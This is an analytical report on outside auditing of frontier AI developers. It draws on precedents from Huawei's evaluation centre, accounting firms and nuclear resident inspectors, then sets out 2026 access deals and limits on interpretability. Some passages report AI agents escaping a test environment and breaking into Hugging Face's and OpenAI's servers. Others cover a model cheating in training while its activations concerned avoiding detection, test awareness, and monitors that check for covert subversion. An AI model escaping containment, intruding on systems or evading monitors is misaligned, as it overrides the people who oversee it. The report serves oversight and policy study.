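The inspectors also had trouble getting Huawei to change how it worked. In 2016 they described many of the faults in its build process, but Huawei rejected the findings. Later work showed the same faults across its product lines, and Huawei then promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. By the end of 2020 it had fixed all the individual vulnerabilities the centre had reported, but the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) records no overall improvement in quality that year. Britain got a detailed list of defects from reading the code, but still had to decide what to do about a supplier that kept producing them.

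The centre's independence was also a concern in its routine work. In 2020, Huawei delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late, and a contractual matter limited the government's choice of products for the centre to examine. The board said the late deliveries had done no harm but insisted that no contract should restrict the choice of products. An AI developer could also restrict an audit through late deliveries or contract terms, without refusing access.

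### When the product changed

The centre always had trouble hiring. In 2014 it had four vacancies, because Britain was short of security specialists and recruits had to be British nationals who could get clearance and would work in Banbury. Some recruits resigned when they saw the vetting questionnaire. The centre responded by automating much of its testing and planning to hire ordinary software testers for routine checks, so that its experts could focus on the hardest analysis. This probably helps explain why it did more evaluations in 2019 than in 2014, although the evaluations in those two years may not have been equally thorough. AI auditors could divide their work in the same way once some of their tests become routine.

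In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's use of chips made with American technology, so Huawei would have to redesign its products and might have to build them with entirely new tools. The NCSC, the part of GCHQ that by then directed the centre's work, judged that the centre could not keep up its existing rate of evaluations if it also had to examine such tools. The centre also could not hire enough people, because other employers were competing for them. The NCSC added that even a fully staffed centre might be unable to gain confidence in the new equipment. In July the British government announced that Huawei would be removed from the country's 5G networks by 2027.

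The sanctions also covered the centre because Huawei owned it, so it had to move into a separate company in November 2020. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that the government had published no annual report on the centre's work since 2021.

The centre seems to have protected Huawei's trade secrets. The summaries of the board's reports for 2014 and for 2018 to 2020 mention no leak of Huawei's code. The staff also worked on only one company's products, so they could not carry know-how from one client to a rival. But copying this for AI would take a lot of experts, almost 200 if five frontier developers each had a centre of 39 people.

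The comparison with AI is weakest on how much inspectors could understand. People wrote Huawei's code, so inspectors could read it and judge it against accepted rules, including Huawei's own. Nobody can read a model's weights this way, and there are no agreed rules for judging them. AI models also change faster. The centre aimed to evaluate each relevant product at least once every two years, by which time an AI developer would have replaced its model several times. Huawei had to consider new designs and tools because of sanctions, while AI developers choose to change their methods within months.

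Britain also had leverage over Huawei that an AI auditor lacks. Huawei accepted the centre because it wanted to sell to British networks, and the government could tell those networks to stop buying.

### Accountants who audit rivals

Accounting firms see many of their clients' secrets, such as costs, contracts and unpublished results. Their professional codes forbid them to disclose this information or use it for anyone's advantage, unless the client agrees or the law requires it. The same firm may audit two competitors, usually with separate teams.

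It is harder to establish whether information passes between the clients anyway. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could carry know-how from one AI company to another, citing a 2021 study of financial audit by Kang and colleagues. That study concerns clients' worries about sharing an audit partner, the accountant in charge of an audit, with a rival. Such worries are weak evidence that auditors pass on secrets, since a client may avoid sharing an auditor for fear of a leak that would never happen. But an AI developer that fears a leak can refuse access whether or not the fear is justified.

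Financial auditors also need one client's secrets less when they audit another, because they check both companies' accounts against the same published standards. AI auditors have few settled standards, so they rely more on what they learned at other developers.

Eight firms dominated the market for large audits in the 1980s, and mergers had reduced them to five by 1998. Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the scandal at its client Enron, leaving Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reported in 2019 that these four carried out 97% of the audits of the country's 350 largest listed companies. At least three quarters of their revenue came from other services, such as consulting, and the authority was concerned that this weakened their focus on audit quality.

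Secrecy and conflicts of interest reduce the choice further. If a company wants to replace its auditor, won't use its main rival's auditor, and can't use the firm that advises it on its finances, it has only one of the four firms left. Regulators have a similar problem, because a penalty that destroyed one firm would leave three. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a comparison of nine industries by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, notes that the client usually chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

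AI auditing could reach the same position without any mergers, since it is starting with few capable firms. A new accounting firm can at least hire qualified staff, because accounting standards change slowly enough for people to study them for years and then use them for decades. But a new AI auditing firm would be hiring people whose knowledge of AI training methods might be out of date within a year.

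### Inspectors at nuclear plants

Some proposals would embed evaluators in AI developers for weeks or months, with access to internal systems and staff. A common model is the resident inspector programme that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began in 1978. Each nuclear plant has at least two full-time inspectors with an office on the site, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector*. Federal regulations require the plant to provide the office rent-free and to give inspectors the same immediate access as regular employees, once the inspectors have met the rules on identification, security and radiation safety.

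The inspectors are federal employees. The NRC recovers most of its budget through fees from the companies it regulates, so the industry largely pays for its own inspection. But a plant can't choose its inspectors, cut their salaries or set their bonuses, as Huawei's managers once did in Banbury. This seems the most useful part of the model for AI, because companies fund the inspections without controlling the inspectors.

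Living near a plant for years can still make an inspector too friendly with its staff. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* (2022) says that inspectors must disclose any earlier relationships with staff and are discouraged from attending social events with them. The NRC also limits how long inspectors can stay at one site. The limit was five years until the late 1990s, when the agency was preparing to test a seven-year limit as it tried to balance objectivity against experience (NRC, 1997).

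In September 2025 the NRC raised the limit from seven years to ten because it was short of inspectors. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025), the memo announcing the decision, refers to continued difficulty in filling the posts. It also opens them to more kinds of scientist and lets inspectors work from home full-time for up to three years at the end of a posting, to spare them an unnecessary move. Staff are to assess later how the changes affect recruitment and retention, but the memo doesn't mention objectivity. The NRC had almost fifty years of experience when it loosened its main protection against familiarity, and AI auditors will probably face the same staffing pressure much sooner.

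Even qualified inspectors may not have the right expertise. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' article *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, a former NRC instructor recalls a recruit who had worked with one of the two main American reactor types for 30 years and was being retrained for the other. The article also cites a survey in which 19% of respondents felt that the agency did not properly consider expertise when it assigned inspectors. The NRC could offer a standard course on each reactor type, but a course on frontier models would soon be outdated because developers keep changing how they build them.

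Moving nuclear inspectors between sites is a good way to keep them from becoming too familiar with one site, but doing the same in AI would create a new risk. An NRC (2026) manual for other nuclear facilities requires resident inspectors to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site, to keep them objective. Electricity companies usually buy their reactors from manufacturers, so they lose little if an inspector has seen a similar one elsewhere. If an embedded evaluator spent a week at a rival AI developer, each company would worry that the evaluator might reveal its trade secrets to the other.

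Long postings also bring fewer benefits in AI. A reactor runs for decades, so an inspector knows the plant far better in the eighth year than in the first. An AI developer would replace its methods many times in eight years, so a resident evaluator would have to keep learning from the staff under inspection. The evaluator would depend on them most for interpretability, where the developer's researchers often have better tools and may still not know why their model behaves as it does. The evaluator would need much less help with questions about the company's conduct, and could check whether the developer ran the safety tests it had promised, or whether managers ignored a warning, without expertise in interpretability.

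## What access have developers given, and on what terms?

Before autumn 2026, no AI developer had anything like a resident inspector. Most outside evaluators had black-box access, often for only a few days before a model's release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risks, that its models had been tested before release by the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests what frontier models can do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence to a developer's safety claims, so the evaluator usually started from a claim the developer had chosen.

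A few outsiders had more access. Apollo could read and edit o3's raw chain of thought. At least one researcher employed elsewhere had an employee's access to a developer's models for a safety project, while bound by confidentiality. In October 2025, Anthropic let METR read an unredacted report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, along with a draft of the company's internal review. Anthropic also answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. METR tried to mark which of its conclusions depended on evidence that readers couldn't see. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the danger from AI agents that these companies use internally. METR stated that none of the four had removed anything important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

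### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety non-profits, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in detail. They show that a developer can open its records to outsiders and still keep much of the control over what they find.

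The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models had taken part, what instructions they had received and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI asked for one of the seven, which was whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. A day before the agreement, METR had written that such an investigation should cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement covered none of these questions. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for repairing them.

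OpenAI also set the period, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. According to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express, Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thinks that intrusion probably matters more for judging how serious the incident was. OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months, but in less depth.

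The investigators couldn't send requests to the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The same access as OpenAI's own staff, which Apollo asks for, would therefore not have helped. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask OpenAI for data and wait for it.

This nearly left them with a poor sample. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a much simpler rule. After removing duplicates, they had about 1,300 in total. To check for missing material, they took 100 random messages from a separate record of the agents' messages to one another and looked for the transcript behind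 each. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. The check was sensible, but both records came from OpenAI, and most of the transcripts still lacked a small part of what the agent had done.

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the researchers back twice, for six days in all, and they worked until ten at night. Ajeya Cotra of METR told the newspaper that their view of the incident changed substantially during that time, and that they learned some of the main facts only on the last day. A report based on only the first two days would have been thinner and, in places, wrong.

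Even six days was far too short for people to read the evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. This used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. METR did not catch the agents lying deliberately but could not rule it out, and it found their judgement much worse than a human researcher's. The researchers probably had little choice of model, because the terms let them study the logs only in OpenAI's offices, and they could hardly have sent the logs to a competitor's model.

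OpenAI had good reason to keep the logs in the building. If the transcripts averaged just one million tokens, they contained 1.3 billion tokens of actions and the raw reasoning that distillers want. OpenAI's limits on the published report are harder to explain. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI cited intellectual property and allowed only 30 in the public version. The researchers paraphrased others. A hundred short passages would be almost worthless for distillation, so OpenAI was either protecting some detail in them or being very cautious.

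OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. For instance, it removed some figures on transcript length and some context on how it had trained and used the main model. OpenAI and METR tried to agree on wording that would tell readers where something was missing, and METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

METR also admitted that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this affected their judgement as they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions. They stood by their conclusions. But a developer can affect a report's tone without a veto if it can decline the next investigation.

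In the same weeks, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had deep access to internal code and documents and could speak to some technical staff. They were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They saw more of OpenAI's systems than the Hugging Face investigators did but could tell the public less. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and this time the researchers had no right to say where it had done so.

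### Promises in September

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same that day. According to Reuters, Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

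Evaluators responded with conditions of their own. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, welcomed calls for embedding from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft and from Elon Musk of xAI. Its signatories ask for at least five things:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No frontier developer owns them, does other significant business with them, or makes their pay depend on what they find.
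2. Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the developer's board. Redaction has a time limit and may protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
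4. Developers don't retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by endangering their funding.
5. Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and rooms as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to relevant staff one to one.

More than 200 researchers had signed the letter by October, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. Some signatories work for evaluators that stood to gain from the terms, including METR, Transluce and AVERI. The letter accepts that developers may redact trade secrets, but only to protect "critical" interests, and it doesn't say who decides which interests are critical. In practice, the developer knows far better than the evaluator what a rival could use.

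At the end of September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* calls it a voluntary pledge, which Trump described as "morally binding". Independent evaluation is one of the accord's four safety measures, but the text doesn't specify how it should be done. OpenAI interprets the measure as independent assessments of its safety controls, whereas the Forum also wants evaluators to examine how a company trains, deploys and oversees its models.

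### What the developers wanted in return

The private negotiations went less smoothly than the pledges suggested. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that findings might reveal trade secrets, and that an evaluator's staff might take what they learned to a rival. To prevent this, the negotiators discussed having the developer's employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

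Both precautions have drawbacks. An observer from the company can stop an evaluator from photographing a screen, but also hears every question, and an employee is unlikely to criticise a manager in front of a colleague. Barring evaluators from working for two developers protects know-how, but leaves fewer of them available when they are already scarce. METR has since reached agreements with both companies, so any bar that survived the talks must apply to individuals, not whole organisations.

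Attackers can also steal a developer's secrets from an evaluator. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A developer that requires evaluators to work on its own devices and premises, as OpenAI did in the monitoring test, is less exposed to a breach at the evaluator.

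Anthropic told Reuters that the account of its demands did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

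These answers contradict the sources less than they seem to. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI can give up approval of the text and still control much of what is published if it decides what counts as confidential. Reuters saw one existing contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

### Three dismissals

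While these talks went on, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at the company. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He says the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was part of his job. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

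Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three researchers wrote in an open letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. OpenAI denied that the decision was related to raising safety concerns and said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. It has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled.

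Nobody outside the company can tell from this who is right, but the dispute could affect audits either way. The Hugging Face investigators relied on conversations with nine OpenAI researchers to understand their data. Employees in that position now know that a misjudged disclosure can cost them their jobs, but they don't know exactly what their former colleagues allegedly disclosed. The Forum's condition on retaliation protects only evaluators, so it doesn't cover these employees.

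### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced terms much closer to the September promises. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

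Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The company compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. Unlike a bank, which doesn't choose its inspectors, Anthropic chose METR.

Anthropic still withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models from METR. Withholding the architecture could rule out much interpretability work, since raw activations reveal a model's width and number of layers. If Anthropic applies this rule strictly, METR would need tools that return only scores or labelled features. The rule won't affect most questions about incidents and company practices.

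METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute publicly.

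In September, Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, became the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Its planned work includes testing models, attacking them to find weaknesses, and checking whether they behave as intended. In October, Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report, and said all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

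METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. Its report of 5 November concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic could censor non-public information and that, according to METR, it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

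Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could serve other companies as a roadmap, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. The evidence about a risk was therefore also a trade secret. His safety argument is plausible, but it supports the same redactions as the commercial one, so an outsider can't tell how much each counted at a company that was about to sell shares to the public, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

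McCandlish said this work was separate from the embedded evaluations and began well before them. The exclusions reported for METR's embedded team don't obviously cover data on the speed of research. If METR studies the subject again under those terms, readers should be able to see more of its evidence, unless Anthropic interprets the exclusions broadly.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it promised them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints. Each assessor's access depends on its task. Apollo will test whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning (training by reward)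 run. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, will judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will help monitor and debug training.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo at length. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Mother Jones report more terms. The table combines these accounts, and a dash means that none of them gives the term.

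| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months, with six people | – | Six weeks; both sides intend about eight more in early 2027 | – |
| Access | Relevant code and training data; rewards and available reasoning from training; queries to checkpoints; flagged behaviour | Queries to checkpoints; transcripts from training and tests; monitoring records, all for one training run | Selected released and unreleased models; OpenAI's alignment tests and results; safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, using Goodfire's own interpretability tools |
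| What OpenAI may withhold | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods; anything too hard to provide, risky for security or protected as intellectual property; but not data merely because it is unfavourable | Anything outside the chosen run and the agreed access | Models and documents it has not approved | – |
| Choice of interviewees | OpenAI selects them; Apollo may suggest people | – | OpenAI approves them | – |
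| Publication | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence; Apollo may explain how this affects its conclusions | – | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Some findings, but mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's access is deep in one respect, because its team can examine the rewards that models earned in training and some of the reasoning that earned them. The team can use this to find out whether training encouraged the models to subvert their safeguards. OpenAI accepts a real competitive risk by allowing this, since the rewards are part of its training recipe.

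The published terms don't mention activations, which Apollo had asked developers for earlier in the year. Apollo may have got the more useful half of its request, given how much training data helped in the auditing experiments. But if a model recognises a test and conceals this in its written reasoning, Apollo will have no obvious way to tell. Goodfire is the only assessor whose stated job is to analyse the models' internals, and OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

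Apollo's rules on interviews also limit what readers will learn. Suppose an engineer tells the team that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if it finds independent proof, such as a gap in the logs, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If Apollo has no such proof and OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the audit's conclusions, but can't reveal what the engineer said.

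Apollo's four-month assessment, the longest of these, is unlikely to produce findings soon. Apollo had not said when it would begin, and even an immediate start would take it into March 2027. On 23 November, a week after OpenAI announced the new agreement, METR's list of publications included nothing from it.

### Is this employee-like access?

Many safety researchers thought OpenAI had promised more than this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Unlike ordinary employees, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an unapproved employee who contacts them.

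METR's task is also smaller than the broad survey of misalignment it proposed in October. For that survey, it ideally wanted as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the agreed scope is "less expansive". Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, says that before he left he saw outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

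Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as a first step and approves of all four choices, but objects that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The agreements instead assign them narrower technical questions. This is a serious omission, because such a check needs no expertise in interpretability and many more people could do it. Evidence that a manager had ignored a warning, for example, might well turn up in Slack.

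OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no settled standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and could use a set process to get company statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

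OpenAI has a fair argument for keeping its Slack messages secret, since years of them would show an assessor which experiments had failed and what the company planned next. Secrecy is a weaker reason for OpenAI to choose the interviewees, because a confidentiality agreement already binds the assessor, OpenAI can redact the report, and Anthropic took a similar risk when it encouraged its staff to speak openly to METR. METR's access at Anthropic nearly meets the standard Altman set in September, while OpenAI's four agreements fall well short of it.

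### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has put more effort into hiding evaluators' prompts from the developer, as in its trial with AVERI. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind's researchers expect this protection to matter most in cybersecurity tests and in evaluations by government bodies. But the trial showed the evaluators nothing about how the company works. Google and Meta did give METR access for its pilot study in early 2026. Google, Meta and xAI all signed the White House accord, but none of them appears to have named an embedded evaluator by early December.

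## Who is able to interpret a frontier model, and could more people learn?

The evaluators who entered Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 mostly study records, training and conduct. Of the four that OpenAI chose, only Goodfire has the stated job of analysing the models' internals. This is partly because of the developers' terms of access and partly because too few people could make use of better terms.

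Interpretability researchers work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Goodfire, at universities such as Northeastern, Harvard and MIT, and at Britain's AI Security Institute, but there are no comparable headcounts for these teams and no good count of the total.

Author lists give a rough idea of how many people can interpret a model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. Its 27 authors all worked at Anthropic, as did the 20 who wrote the paper on natural language autoencoders (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues). Five people appear on both lists, so the two papers had 42 contributors from one company. Outside the developers, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research lab Transluce,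 also traces computations and has four authors. These counts are imprecise because an author list may include someone who helped for a week and omit a colleague who was busy with something else.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Nineteen were about mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that tries to work out a model's computations step by step. It was the second most common subject, after better ways of training models on human feedback. The count left out universities and other companies, so it doesn't show what share of interpretability research the three developers do.

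Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector and that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. She gives no source for either figure, and both describe AI as a whole rather than interpretability specifically. She also writes that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies that build them, which is plausible, but she gives no count.

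Some of the best-known outsiders learned the work inside a developer. Goodfire drew its team partly from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to SVDaily, which reported in April 2025 that the company had raised $50 million less than a year after its founding. Investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February 2026. Expertise leaves the developers when people do, but it can easily end up in another well-funded company.

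### What keeps the expertise in a few companies

People learn interpretability by practising on models, so they learn most about models whose internals they can access. In March 2025, Bau, McGrath and colleagues reported in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* that research on the internals of reasoning models was concentrating on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. They considered OpenAI's reasoning models better, and those models had come out earlier, but OpenAI gave researchers no access to their internals. Three of the four authors had an interest in wider access, because Bau directs the National Deep Inference Fabric and two others co-founded Goodfire and Transluce.

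Lack of access also affects which questions researchers study. Moller, in *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, describes researchers who give up on questions that require internals and settle for those they can test from outside. Interpretability, she writes, becomes "shallow for outsiders and deep for insiders". A researcher who has spent five years on questions that don't need activations will not know how to use them just because a developer grants access.

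Engineering is a separate obstacle. A large model runs across many chips, and its activations exist only briefly, so someone has to write software that copies them from the right place at the right moment. In the enclave test by McCann-Sayles and Verma, recording activations more than tripled the running time even without encryption. Anthropic built a system called Garcon for this work on large models and has published a description of it. An outside team can learn from the description but still needs engineers to build and maintain a similar system.

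Those engineers and researchers are expensive. Hatheway says universities can't match what companies pay, though she gives no salaries. Government institutes presumably can't either. Reliable figures on what interpretability researchers earn would help show how much public money could narrow the gap.

Some know-how never reaches the public. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies may withhold safety research because it would also help competitors build more capable models, or because nobody wants to write a paper. They considered interpretability research relatively unproblematic to publish, so the second reason may matter more for interpretability. Researchers also rarely write up everything that failed. Anthropic, for example, says it tried several ways of coping with the huge number of features in a transcript "with varying degrees of success". It published one of them, which averages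 the activations over a whole turn of a conversation, so a 500-token reply produces one list of numbers to interpret instead of 500. A newcomer would have to rediscover most of the others and find out which ones don't work.

### The cost of storing and mapping activations

Computing power is the easiest of these obstacles to put into figures. According to Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a layer's list of activations for one token usually contains several thousand numbers. If it has 8,192 numbers of two bytes each, recording one layer for a billion tokens requires

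8,192 × 2 × 1,000,000,000 bytes ≈ 16.4 terabytes.

Llama 3.3 70B, the open-weight model in *AuditBench*, has 80 layers and lists of this length. Recording all the lists would take about 1,310 terabytes.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope projects, which are collections of sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma models, illustrate how much storage interpretability research can require. Google DeepMind reported storing about 20 pebibytes of activations for the first collection, in 2024, and about 110 petabytes of data for the second, in 2025. The table compares the monthly cost of storing these amounts at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte.

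| Data stored | Terabytes | Assumed monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, a billion tokens | 16.4 | $330 |
| All 80 layers, a billion tokens | 1,310 | $26,000 |
| Gemma Scope | 22,500 | $450,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 110,000 | $2.2 million |

Google DeepMind owns its data centres and does not need to keep the files for long, so the last two costs indicate scale rather than its actual spending. Researchers can avoid storage by running the model again whenever they need its activations, but then they pay for more computation. Google DeepMind said the first collection took about 15% of the computing power used to train the Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights. Neither collection covers a model with more than 27 billion weights, and a frontier model is probably many times larger.

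A university could afford to record one layer, which is often all an auditor needs. In the lie-detection experiment by Goyal and colleagues, the last hidden layer provided nearly all the benefit, and the probes needed only a few thousand replies. Cost is therefore a weak excuse for the lack of outside probing, though it explains much better why outsiders don't make complete maps of large models.

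### What only Anthropic could do

Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe work that no outsider could have done with only the finished weights. For Claude Mythos Preview, the company trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of a snapshot saved during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behavior. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic used gradients to find which features affected the model's behavior.

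It also used the features to monitor training. According to *Section 4b*, another summary of the same card, an automated system regularly sampled transcripts during post-training and looked for features linked to cheating, deception, test awareness and distress. To repeat this, an outsider would need the transcripts and the version of the model that existed each time they were sampled.

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* describes two other investigations. In one, Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the texts produced from its activations were about avoiding detection. In the other, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the texts helped researchers find the training data responsible. The second result is easier to trust because researchers could examine that data directly, but only someone with access to Anthropic's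 training data could have done so.

Outsiders also lack records of how people use the model. Dubach reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that Anthropic's autoencoders detected signs of test awareness on 26% of the problems in a programming benchmark, compared with fewer than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to let the company train on. The low rate in real conversations shows that the tool doesn't detect test awareness everywhere, which would make the 26% meaningless. An outsider who had the weights but no real conversations could not make that comparison.

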